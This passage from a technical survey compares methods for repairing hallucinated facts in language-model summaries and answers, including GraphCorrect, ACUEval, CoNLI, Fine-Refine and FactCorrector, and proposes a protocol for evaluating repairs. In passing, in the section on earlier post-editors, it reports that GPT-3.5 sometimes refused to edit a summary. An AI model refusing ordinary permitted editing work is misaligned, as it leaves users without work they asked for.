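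F4 shows a gap in the method. Suppose the extractor wrote it as (residents, complained about, Mill Bridge). The source has no correct version of this triple, but the prompt requires one and doesn't let the model answer that none exists. The model might return (council, approved repairs to, Mill Bridge), which the source supports. The second call would have to replace the complaint with this triple, and the sentence would end "after the council approved repairs to Mill Bridge". The sentence would be absurd, even though every fact in it would pass the check.

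A small change to the prompts would fix this. The first prompt could let the model answer "no correction available", and the model could then get a separate prompt to remove the old triple's information from the output.

When an output has several flagged triples, each insertion should start from the text that the previous one produced. If every insertion starts from the original output, the result is several versions, each with only one error corrected.

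### ACUEval: all the failed facts in one prompt

Wan and colleagues repair the summary with a single call to GPT-4. The prompt contains the source, the summary and a comment listing every fact that failed the ACUEval check. They ask the model to address every point while changing the summary as little as possible. The comment identifies the errors but doesn't give the correct information, so the model has to find it in the source.

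For Mill Bridge, the comment would list F3 and F4, and one response could correct the cost and remove the complaint.

The comment always introduces the list as facts that the source "does not mention". This is accurate for F4 but misleading for F3, because the source does give a cost. A model that took the comment literally might delete the cost instead of correcting it. With a three-label verifier, the prompt could list contradicted facts to correct separately from unsupported facts to remove.

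One of the paper's examples is a summary reporting that the rugby club Sale Sharks will sign Josh Strauss "on a three-year deal". The article does not give the length of the contract, but it mentions that Strauss qualified to play for Scotland after three years of residency, and the summariser may have confused the two. The repair deletes only that phrase. When the prompt contained GPT-4's own general critique of the summary instead of a list of failed facts, the revised summary still included the three-year deal.

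Another example shows the risk of letting a model edit the whole text. A summary of an article about Real Madrid says Karim Benzema is returning from injury against Malaga. The model correctly changes the opponent to Atlético Madrid, but it also adds that Benzema will partner Cristiano Ronaldo, a detail from the article that was not in the summary.

The same repair introduces an error into a clumsy but accurate line. The original was a fragment listing three players "plus whoever Ancelotti calls upon to replace Modric". The repair makes it a full sentence in which all of them "will replace Modric", but according to the article, only the unnamed player will.

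### Comparing the two designs

| | GraphCorrect | ACUEval |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for k flagged facts | 2k | 1 |
| Times the model reads the source | k | 1 |
| What limits the changes | Each call has only one triple to correct or insert | An instruction to change as little as possible |
| Fluency | Separate insertions can fit together badly | The model can adjust the whole text at once |
| Main risk of new errors | A forced replacement where the source has none | Extra details, or changes to sentences that were correct |

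GraphCorrect's corrected summaries stayed closer to the original wording than those from a prompt that asked for a correction without identifying the error. GraphCorrect suits a long output with a few wrong values, where most of the text should stay unchanged. ACUEval's design is better for Mill Bridge, because both errors are in one sentence and one needs deleting.

A compromise is to have the model rewrite only the sentences that contain flagged facts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, tested this at Microsoft on 200 summaries. They compared a prompt that had GPT-4 reason at length and rewrite the whole text with one that had it reason less and rewrite only the flagged sentences.

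The full rewrite corrected 66.0 per cent of the hallucinations, by GPT-4's own count, and the partial one 44.7 per cent. But the full rewrite used an average of 587 output tokens, compared with 130 for the partial one. The prompts differed in the amount of reasoning as well as the amount of rewriting, so the test does not show which caused the difference in accuracy. A prompt that combines full reasoning with a partial rewrite might keep much of the accuracy while leaving the correct sentences unchanged.

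### A gate for proposed edits

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) built a pipeline that, unlike GraphCorrect and ACUEval, requires an edit to pass a check before it enters the text. They tested it on RAGTruth, the collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents.

1. A trained detector selects the answers that seem to contain a hallucination. The others stay as they are.
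2. A program splits each selected answer into claims using fixed rules.
3. Qwen-2.5-32B scores each claim against the full source, with the same formula as ACUEval.
4. Claims that score at least 0.50 stay, and the rest go to repair.

The pipeline has three settings, each of which adds an action to the one before:

| Setting | First attempt | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only | Delete the claim | – |
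| Extractive | Substitute the source fragment that overlaps most with the claim | Delete |
| Generative | Have a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, rewrite the claim | Try the source fragment, then delete |

Every substitute or rewrite has to pass a "do-no-harm gate". The program looks for numbers, dates and names that are not in the source, and the verifier then scores the edited text again. The gate rejected nearly half of the smaller model's rewrites.

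In one recorded case, an answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the possible prison term but not the arrest date, and the verifier scored the whole claim 0.00.

- Removal only deletes the claim, including the correct prison term.
- The extractive setting substitutes a sentence from the source: "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison."
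- The generative setting produces "She could face 15 years in prison."

The rewrite is the best of the three because it removes the date and keeps the rest of the original wording. But the problem arose because the splitter left two facts in one claim. If it had separated the arrest from the prison term, only the arrest would have failed, and deletion would have given almost the same result as the rewrite. Better splitting can reduce the need for rewriting.

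The test for new names and numbers takes little compute, but a wrong edit can pass it by accident. In the Strauss example, "a three-year deal" could pass because the article contains "three years" in another context. The test can also reject a correct number written in a different form, as can the digit comparison in Hobbs and Hinson's detector. The verifier's second score can catch wrong edits that pass the first test, but it comes from the same model that scored the original claim. If that model tends to miss a certain kind of error, it will probably miss it in a rewrite too.

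### Passing on the verifier's reasons

If the prompt only lists the failed facts, the model has to work out what is wrong with each one. *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents CoNLI, a method developed at Microsoft that uses the verifier's explanations as instructions for the repair.

CoNLI first has a language model check each whole sentence against the source, without splitting it into facts. If the sentence passes, a separate tool finds the names, dates, amounts and similar items in it, and the model checks the sentence again for each item, judging only that item. The sentence fails if any item is wrong. In the Mill Bridge output, if the sentence check missed the wrong cost, the model would then check "£3 million" alone. The second stage can't catch a wrong verb, such as "rejected" for "approved",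 because the tool doesn't mark verbs.

With GPT-4, the extra stage raised F1 for unfaithful summaries from 0.578 to 0.628 on a set of 2,130 summaries, half of them with artificial errors. F1 for faithful summaries fell from 0.753 to 0.725, which suggests that the item checks also produced false alarms.

The repair prompt contains the source, the original text and the reasons each flagged sentence failed. A reason can include the correct value, such as a cost of £2 million stated in the source. The model follows these reasons without rechecking the errors, and decides only whether to remove or rewrite each flagged sentence. Lei and colleagues chose this design so that the model could focus on fluency. However, a false alarm leads directly to an unnecessary edit.

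On 4,170 question–answer pairs, half of them with artificial errors, the share of answers in which CoNLI found no hallucination rose from 24 to 80 per cent after repair. This figure alone would be weak evidence, because CoNLI had also guided the repairs. The average score from AlignScore, a separate metric, also rose from 28 to 76.

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) likewise separates finding an error, describing it and correcting it. All its repair prompts include an instruction to edit as little as possible.

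### Repeating the repair

A single repair may miss an error or introduce another, so some systems check the new text and try again. *Fine-Refine* (Chen, Gan and Purver, 2026), a method for chatbots, repeats the check and repair a fixed number of times. In each round, a language model splits the reply into facts and labels each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, using four passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The same model then revises the reply with these labels in the prompt.

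Each fact also gets a fluency score, intended to stop corrections from making the reply awkward. A small language model, GPT-2, computes the *perplexity* q of each fact, which is high when the wording is unusual. The score is

e = 1 − (q − lowest q) / (highest q − lowest q + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is relative to the other facts in the reply. If a reply has two facts, one normally scores about 0 and the other 1, even when both read perfectly well. The scores made little difference. After one round with the model Qwen3-8B, the share of supported facts was 79.4 per cent both with and without them.

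Most of the improvement came in the first round. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on a set of conversations about topics such as history and biology:

| Rounds of repair | Supported facts, among those that could be checked (%) | Facts without enough information (%) | Naturalness, rated by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2 | 54.3 | 2.93 |
| 1 | 79.4 | 50.1 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 49.4 | 2.84 |
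| 3 | 80.9 | 48.4 | 2.84 |

The third round added only 0.1 points to the share of supported facts. With about eight facts per reply, each round takes roughly ten calls to the model: one to split the reply, eight to check the facts and one to revise it.

The first column of results leaves out about half of the facts, because the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted them. A faithfulness check against a fixed source would count such facts as unsupported, so the figures do not measure how well Fine-Refine would do at that task.

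In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025), a language model rates a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 5, the same model edits the summary in a separate session, and the process repeats up to five times. Most summaries reached a 5 within four rounds. Stopping at a rating of 4 took fewer rounds but produced less faithful summaries.

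Several rounds may have been necessary partly because the prompt asks the model to name only one wrong passage, even if there are more. Using a list of all the failed facts should reduce the number of rounds.

Editing was far less successful when it ran in the same session as the rating. Lee and colleagues do not explain why, but a fresh session at least keeps the model's earlier answers out of the next prompt.

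### When to stop

Repair can stop once every fact in the repaired text passes the entailment check. The program should extract the facts again for this check, because the old list omits any facts the repair added.

Each extra attempt also gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong rewrite, so retrying until the text passes partly selects for errors the verifier misses. Suppose a verifier catches 70 per cent of unsupported facts, its errors are independent, and the model keeps producing wrong versions of the same fact. The chance that the verifier accepts one of them within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent.

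A low limit on the number of repair rounds is therefore safer and uses less compute. Fine-Refine's results suggest that two rounds are usually enough. It also makes sense to stop early if a round does not reduce the number of flagged facts, or if the text returns to an earlier version. The program should keep the best version so far, since the latest may be worse.

Facts that still fail at the limit need a fallback. The system can delete an unsupported addition like F4. If a failed fact is essential to the text, a person should decide what to do, or the system can withhold the whole output. Wang and colleagues describe a service that at first blocked every output with a detected hallucination, 3.2 per cent of the total. After they added a rewriting step, it blocked only 0.58 per cent. Rewriting left the median response time unchanged but added 4.7 seconds at the 98th percentile.

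### Earlier post-editors

Before general language models could follow such prompts, researchers trained special models, often called *post-editors*, to correct summaries. Two systems from 2020, one by Cao and others and one by Dong and others, mostly corrected wrong names and other entities, which are common errors and easy to swap. According to Lee and colleagues, CompEdit (2022) instead shortened sentences to remove entities absent from the source. In their tests, it changed 77 per cent of the unfaithful summaries in one collection but only 6 per cent in another. Early prompted models also had problems. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to edit a summary, and its edits often changed the content considerably.

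ZeroFEC, from Huang, Chan and Ji (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, used question answering to find the right value. One of their examples is the false claim that the television series *Fuller House* won't air on Netflix:

1. A program picks out parts of the claim that might be wrong, such as "won't air on Netflix".
2. One model writes a question about that part: "Does Fuller House air on Netflix?"
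3. Another model answers it from the evidence: "Yes".
4. A third turns the question and answer into a candidate correction: "Fuller House airs on Netflix."
5. The program scores every candidate and picks the best.

A candidate's score is the probability that the evidence entails it plus its ROUGE-1 overlap with the original claim. For the *Fuller House* correction, this was 0.72 + 0.71 = 1.43. The original claim is also a candidate. Its overlap with itself is 1, so it would have won with an entailment probability above 0.43. Including the original prevents needless edits to correct claims, but it also leaves wrong claims unchanged if the entailment model scores them too high. Huang and colleagues examined 50 failed corrections and traced most of them to the entailment model.

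Another system in their comparison changed the false claim to say that the series isn't airing on HBO. That was true when the series began, but the evidence doesn't mention HBO, so the corrected claim was unsupported.

### Repairs that go wrong

A rewrite can repeat the error in different words. If the source gives £2 million and the model changes "£3 million" to "three million pounds", a search for the old wording will find nothing wrong, but a new entailment check should catch the error. Vaguer wording is harder to catch. "A multi-million-pound repair" would pass the check, but it doesn't give the reader the actual figure.

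A replacement can be true but irrelevant. In one of Mulakkayala and colleagues' cases, an answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. The extractive setting replaced this with a source sentence that described the menu as "too scattered and overwhelming". The gate accepted the sentence because the source supports it and it contains no new names or numbers. To prevent this, the program can also ask the model whether the new text answers the same question as the old, and delete the claim if it doesn't.

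Repairs can also break references in the surrounding text. If a summary names the mayor in one sentence and calls her "she" in the next, deleting the first sentence leaves the pronoun without a name. Removing F4 would cause the same problem if a later sentence began "Their campaign". The replacement about the menu still starts with "Additionally", although it no longer adds to an earlier point.

A reply in a conversation may refer to text outside itself. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks about decans, groups of stars in ancient Egyptian astronomy, and then how many "signs" there are. The original reply is that there are 36 signs in the decan. Fine-Refine changes this to 36 decans, which is more accurate, but the new reply neither uses the user's word nor explains the change. A language model's rating of how well the reply fits the conversation fell from 2.99 to 2.04. A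 final pass can repair pronouns and connecting words, but its prompt should forbid new information, and the result needs another check.

The last danger is **editing correct text**. In a human review of Wang and colleagues' service, the detector flagged 25 of 630 bullet points. Ten of the 25 had nothing wrong with them. The other 15 contained a hallucination, and the rewriting fixed 10 of those. Mulakkayala and colleagues' pipeline edited 83.5 per cent of the flagged answers that human annotators had marked as free of hallucinations.

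A stricter threshold for repair reduces such edits, and so does a prompt that lets the model leave a flagged fact unchanged. The prompts for GraphCorrect and ACUEval present the error as certain, which discourages the model from leaving the fact alone. A program can also compare the old and new versions word by word and reject any change outside the sentences with flagged facts. That comparison would have preserved the line about Modric's replacement in the Real Madrid summary, provided the checker had not flagged it.

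## Testing whether repair worked

The simplest test of a repair is to run the checker again and count the errors it still finds. This can overstate the improvement, because the repairs were based on the same checker's output. If the checker wrongly flags a correct fact, deleting that fact counts as a success. If it misses an invented fact, the error stays in the text uncounted.

Suppose a verifier caught the wrong cost in the Mill Bridge output, wrongly flagged the month and missed the complaint. The repaired text might be "The council approved £2 million of repairs to Mill Bridge after residents complained." Every fact now passes the check, but the text has lost the correct month and kept the invented complaint.

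### Scores from the checker that guided the repair

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphCorrect, which repairs one triple at a time, in this circular way. They compared it with a direct prompt that asks for a corrected summary without identifying the error. The table shows the percentage of detected hallucinations that the same checker no longer found afterwards, first for the direct prompt and then for GraphCorrect:

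| Verifier | SummEval | QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail | QAGS, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 48.6 → 55.1 | 38.5 → 58.7 | 63.2 → 69.5 |
| TRUE | 49.6 → 59.5 | 42.7 → 53.7 | 70.8 → 66.7 |
| TrueTeacher | 53.1 → 59.8 | 47.1 → 59.6 | 71.1 → 69.3 |

GraphCorrect did better than the direct prompt on the longer summaries, but worse on the short BBC ones with two of the three verifiers. Sansford and colleagues call these corrections "believed" and recommend assessing the method by hand.

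Some hallucinations may have been counted as repaired only by chance. The output of the model that extracted the triples varied randomly between runs, so a summary that narrowly failed the first check could pass the second unchanged. Checking the unedited summaries twice would show how often this happens. The effect should help both repair methods about equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either percentage alone.

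GraphCorrect's corrected summaries had a ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.80 to 0.92 with the uncorrected ones, compared with 0.64 to 0.84 for the direct prompt. But a program that changed nothing would score 1, so this overlap means little without a count of the errors fixed.

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 revise 100 summaries in which ACUEval had found errors, using different kinds of feedback. They scored the revised summaries with both ACUEval and G-Eval, which prompts a language model for a rating from 1 to 5.

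| Feedback in the repair prompt | ACUEval score (out of 100) | G-Eval score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 54.3 | 2.80 |
| G-Eval's written critique | 79.1 | 4.43 |
| Failed questions from QAFactEval | 83.9 | 4.70 |
| Failed facts from ACUEval | 97.1 | 4.88 |

On the ACUEval scale, ACUEval's feedback achieved 94 per cent of the possible improvement and G-Eval's critique achieved 54 per cent. On the G-Eval scale, the figures were 95 and 74 per cent. ACUEval's list of failed facts was the better feedback on both scales, but its lead was about half as large on G-Eval, which was not used to find those facts. On the BBC summaries, QAFactEval's feedback scored slightly higher than ACUEval's on G-Eval, at 4.85 against 4.79.

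G-Eval is not fully independent here either, because GPT-4 wrote all the revisions and also ran the evaluation. A model may score its own text higher. No person rated the revised summaries.

### Deleting, substituting and rewriting on RAGTruth

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the three settings of their pipeline using judges from three model families. Their detector had flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set. The flagged answers contained 7,926 facts, of which the verifier sent 3,014 to repair. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each judge found a hallucination. Some figures come from adding or subtracting published differences, and the 75 per cent figure is a weighted average of published results.

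| | Unedited | Removal only | Extractive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| **Text kept (%)** | 100 | 64 | 75 | 80 |

All three judges ranked the settings in the same order. Deletion reduced judged hallucination the most but kept the least text, and rewriting did the reverse. Even the generative setting deleted more than half of the flagged facts (1,642 of 3,014) as a last resort.

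The size of the measured improvement varies widely between judges. With Qwen-2.5-32B as judge, deletion lowered the hallucination rate by 39 percentage points. With Llama as judge, the rate started at almost the same level but fell by only 26 points. Qwen was also the verifier that guided the repairs, so its larger drop may partly reflect repairs that suited it, although the two models may also differ in other ways. Gemma flagged hallucinations in nearly every answer both before and after repair, so its results showed little improvement.

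None of these judges can measure how many errors remain. Human annotators had found no hallucination in 176 of the 916 answers. Before repair, Qwen flagged 74 per cent of those clean answers, Llama 78 per cent and Gemma 98 per cent. A repair that fixed every real error and changed nothing else might therefore leave Qwen flagging about three-quarters of all the answers. After deletion it flagged only 54 per cent, so deletion probably removed a lot of text that the annotators had accepted.

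*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges. Kappa with the human labels on the unedited answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma.

The verifier's false alarms explain much of the lost text. Mulakkayala and colleagues checked 6,921 of the facts against the words that annotators had marked as hallucinated. The verifier flagged 2,584 facts, but only 1,035 of those overlapped a marked error, a precision of 0.40. Its recall was 0.86. It wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the facts without a marked error, well above the 5 per cent assumed in the earlier calculation of how false alarms accumulate.

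A stricter threshold would not have solved this. Flagging only facts with a support score below 0.10, instead of 0.50, raised precision to just 0.46 and lowered recall to 0.79. Some of the apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators missed, but finding out how many would require a new human review.

The false alarms also explain why the pipeline edited most of the clean answers. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 facts from each clean answer it edited. Rewriting kept 90 per cent of the text in clean answers, compared with 75 per cent for deletion.

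The results also depend on the task. As measured by Qwen, deletion lowered the rate by about 48 points for summaries and answers to questions, but by only 34 points for descriptions written from structured data. Those descriptions made up 63 per cent of the responses, so they affect the averages most. The verifier sent half of the facts to repair in answers to questions and a third in summaries, which suggests that each task needs its own threshold.

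The detector had also missed 203 unfaithful answers, which never reached the repair step. Results for the flagged answers alone therefore overstate the effect of repair on the whole collection.

Mulakkayala and colleagues do not recommend any of the settings, because they did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent. The share of text kept is a poor substitute for those measurements, because it counts even the irrelevant sentence about the restaurant's menu as preserved content.

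### Expert checks on cardiology answers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* has firmer evidence because people checked the claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from European cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims in up to three rounds. The researchers ran this three times with each of four retrieval methods, producing 1,920 final answers.

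They reviewed all 606 claims the verifier had refuted in the first round, and a practising internist confirmed the ones they considered genuine errors. Only 284 were genuine. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the remaining 87 followed a different source or edition. The verifier's precision was between 45 and 51 per cent, depending on the retrieval method.

After repair, 32 answers, or 1.7 per cent of the total, contained a genuine error. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, down from 284 before repair, a reduction of about sixfold. Comparing 284 with 32 would overstate the reduction as ninefold, because the first number counts claims and the second counts answers. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors.

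Even 49 is too low, because it includes only claims that the verifier still refuted. To look for errors the verifier had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. The estimated error rate was 3.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7), which would mean about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the pipeline accepted, more than the 284 it caught. One of the wrong answers gave a threshold for a rapid atrial rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

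The same claim often came up in several runs, so the researchers also grouped the repeats. The table shows what happened to the groups that were genuine errors and to those that the verifier had refuted by mistake:

| Result of the repair | Genuine errors (59) | Correct claims refuted by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| The final claim was correct | 38 | 18 |
| The model weakened the claim | 8 | 17 |
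| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| The model kept the claim unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| The verifier still refuted it after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Results differed between runs | 2 | 5 |

Repair fixed almost two-thirds of the genuine errors. But it also introduced an error into one in five of the correct claims that had been wrongly refuted, because the rewriting model followed an instruction to fix a problem that did not exist.

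Between 85 and 95 per cent of runs, depending on the retrieval method, ended with no refuted claims. This is weak evidence that the answers were correct, since a claim can also pass because the model made it too vague to refute or the verifier missed the error.

One internist made all the expert judgements. The model also answered from memory, so the mix of errors may differ from that in summaries of a supplied document.

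### Deliberate errors

Researchers can also start from texts with known errors. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, built the VELI5 collection from 17,522 questions and answers. Half of the answers are popular replies from a Reddit forum, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate factual errors. Each answer comes with a corrected version. The paper presents these versions as ground truth, but its own repair method, FactCorrector, produced them.

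FactCorrector splits an answer into facts and searches the web for evidence. It links facts and passages that support or contradict each other, and combines these links to estimate the probability that each fact is true. It then puts the facts that fail into a repair prompt with the evidence against them. Because the evidence comes from the web, the method tests factuality, not faithfulness to a supplied source.

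On 200 VELI5 answers, with Mixtral as the language model, FactCorrector raised the share of supported facts from 0.70 to 0.93. This test was circular too, since the same fact-checking method and language model guided the repair and scored the result. Simply prompting the model to correct the answer, without giving it any evidence, raised the share to 0.91. With Granite as the language model, the simple prompt reached 0.94 and FactCorrector 0.93.

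Part of the gain may come from added text. The corrected Mixtral answers averaged 15 facts, compared with 8 in the originals. An answer with 8 facts and a supported share of 0.70 has about 2.4 unsupported facts. Adding 7 supported facts would raise the share to 0.84 even if none of the unsupported facts were corrected.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also had people check 30 of the corrections, fact by fact. On average, FactCorrector corrected 67 per cent of the wrong facts in an answer but failed to preserve 28 per cent of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong facts and 4.4 correct ones, so it lost roughly four correct facts for every five errors it fixed. The sample is small and the results varied widely between answers, but the automatic scores did not show losses on this scale.

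Another of their tests directly measures whether repair damages true claims. It uses 100 true claims, each with one passage that supports it and one that contradicts it, so the right action is always to leave the claim alone. A separate language model judged whether each claim still meant the same after correction. FactCorrector preserved the meaning in 60 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model it used. Misleading evidence can evidently make a repair system spoil a true statement, which matters most when a program finds the source by searching.

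### Minimal edits to news summaries

A system that edits very little can avoid damage, but it may also fix very little. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested a cautious method called MECV on 100 news summaries, of which 43 were faithful and 57 contained a small deliberate error, such as a changed name or date. Xie and Ni had the correct version of each summary, so they could compare every repair with it.

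MECV extracts up to ten claims from a summary. Two language models then rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly evidence from the start of the article, Wikipedia and a web search contradicts each claim. If a claim's average rating is above 0.5, a third model plans a correction and changes only the affected words.

MECV left all 43 faithful summaries unchanged. On the 57 with errors, it lowered an NLI model's average score for contradiction with the correct version only from 72 to 69 out of 100, while the faithful summaries scored 2. The entailment score rose from 21 to 25, about the increase expected from fully correcting three or four of the 57. When Xie and Ni used Llama-3.3-70B as the third model, MECV made no edits.

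MECV's overall factuality rating was 82, only one point above the 81 for the unedited summaries. Almost all of that score therefore comes from text MECV left unchanged, as does most of its lead over the 60 that Xie and Ni quote for an earlier repair method.

Three people with training in journalism or information science also rated 50 summaries before and after repair, without knowing which was which. The average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. That increase is hard to reconcile with so few edits. If MECV corrected about two of the 50 summaries, and each went from the lowest rating to the highest, the average would rise by only 0.16. Separate ratings for edited and unedited summaries would show where the increase came from.

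### Feedback on facts or on sentences

A repair prompt can list the wrong facts or the sentences that contain them. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, compared the two on biographies GPT-3 wrote. GPT-4o corrected each biography with a list of suspect facts, a list of suspect sentences, or no list. It then judged the corrected sentences against Wikipedia.

| Feedback | Factual sentences (%) | Non-factual sentences (%) | Refused (%) |
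|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 74 | 4 |
| Suspect sentences | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Suspect facts | 31 | 64 | 5 |

The list of facts helped more, which supports splitting a text before repair. However, FactSelfCheck compares facts with a language model's other answers to the same question, not with a source as a faithfulness check would. Facts that few of those answers support get a high hallucination score. If 15 of 20 answers support a fact, its score is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. A mistake that the model makes every time would get a score of 0.

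GPT-4o had no source during the correction either, so it had to recall the right facts from memory, which is probably why most sentences were still wrong. With the source in the prompt, a model might find the error in a flagged sentence without help, so listing facts could help less.

The comparison changed the detector as well as the form of the feedback. The suspect sentences came from an older method, SelfCheckGPT, and the researchers chose both thresholds on the same biographies they used for the test. A cleaner experiment would use one detector and compare listing the facts it flagged with listing the sentences that contain them.

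### A test protocol

A good test tracks individual facts through the repair. The sample should include outputs the detector flagged, outputs it passed, and some that people have judged faithful. Annotators then check the facts against the source before and after repair, without knowing which version they are reading.

Suppose a set of outputs contains 1,000 facts, 50 of them unsupported. As in the earlier example of repair thresholds, the verifier flags 35 unsupported facts and 48 supported ones. The human review might find the following:

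| What happened | Facts |
|---|---|
| Unsupported fact corrected or deleted | 30 |
| Unsupported fact flagged but still wrong | 5 |
| Unsupported fact that the verifier missed | 15 |
| Supported fact preserved | 920 |
| Supported fact lost | 24 |
| Supported fact turned into an error | 6 |
| New unsupported fact added by the repair | 2 |

If the verifier accepts everything except the five facts that are still wrong, the number of facts it flags falls from 83 to 5, or by 94 per cent. The actual number of errors falls from 50 to 28 (5 + 15 + 6 + 2), or by 44 per cent, and the outputs lose 24 correct facts.

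**A separate judge** can extend the test to more outputs than people have time to read. It should come from a different model family than the verifier and the repair model, and it needs its own check against human labels. If it catches a share r of unfaithful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of faithful ones, the true share of unfaithful outputs is approximately

(share flagged − f) / (r − f)

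For example, if r is 0.90, f is 0.20 and the judge flags 34 per cent of the repaired outputs, about 20 per cent are actually unfaithful. Both rates have to be measured on repaired text, because editing can change them. Applying Qwen's rates from the unedited RAGTruth answers to its results after repair would give a negative estimate of the number of unfaithful answers.

**Human labels** are most useful where two models disagree. In the cardiology study, a second model disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims. The internist found errors in 3 of those 11, but in only 2 of 89 claims drawn at random from the other 289. To estimate the overall error rate, each group has to count in proportion to its size:

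(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2 per cent

Reading only the disputed claims would find errors quickly but greatly overstate how common they are.

**Retention** should be the share of supported facts that remain after repair, not the share of characters or words. In the example, 920 of 950 supported facts remain, or 97 per cent. This measure does not reward a system for keeping an error or for replacing a fact with an irrelevant sentence. Facts that the repair adds need to be counted separately, so that they do not offset the facts it loses.

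Evaluations should report damage to correct text separately, preferably using outputs that had no errors before repair. A small sample can miss such damage. If reviewers find none in 100 edited outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

Measuring **usefulness** requires readers. Mulakkayala and colleagues propose a blind study in which people rate each version for factual support, completeness, helpfulness and fluency, and choose the one they prefer. Readers could also answer questions using only the repaired text. A resident who read only "The council approved repairs to Mill Bridge", for example, could not tell what the repairs cost. The comparison should include the unedited output and a version with the flagged facts deleted, because a complicated repair is worthwhile only if readers prefer it to both.
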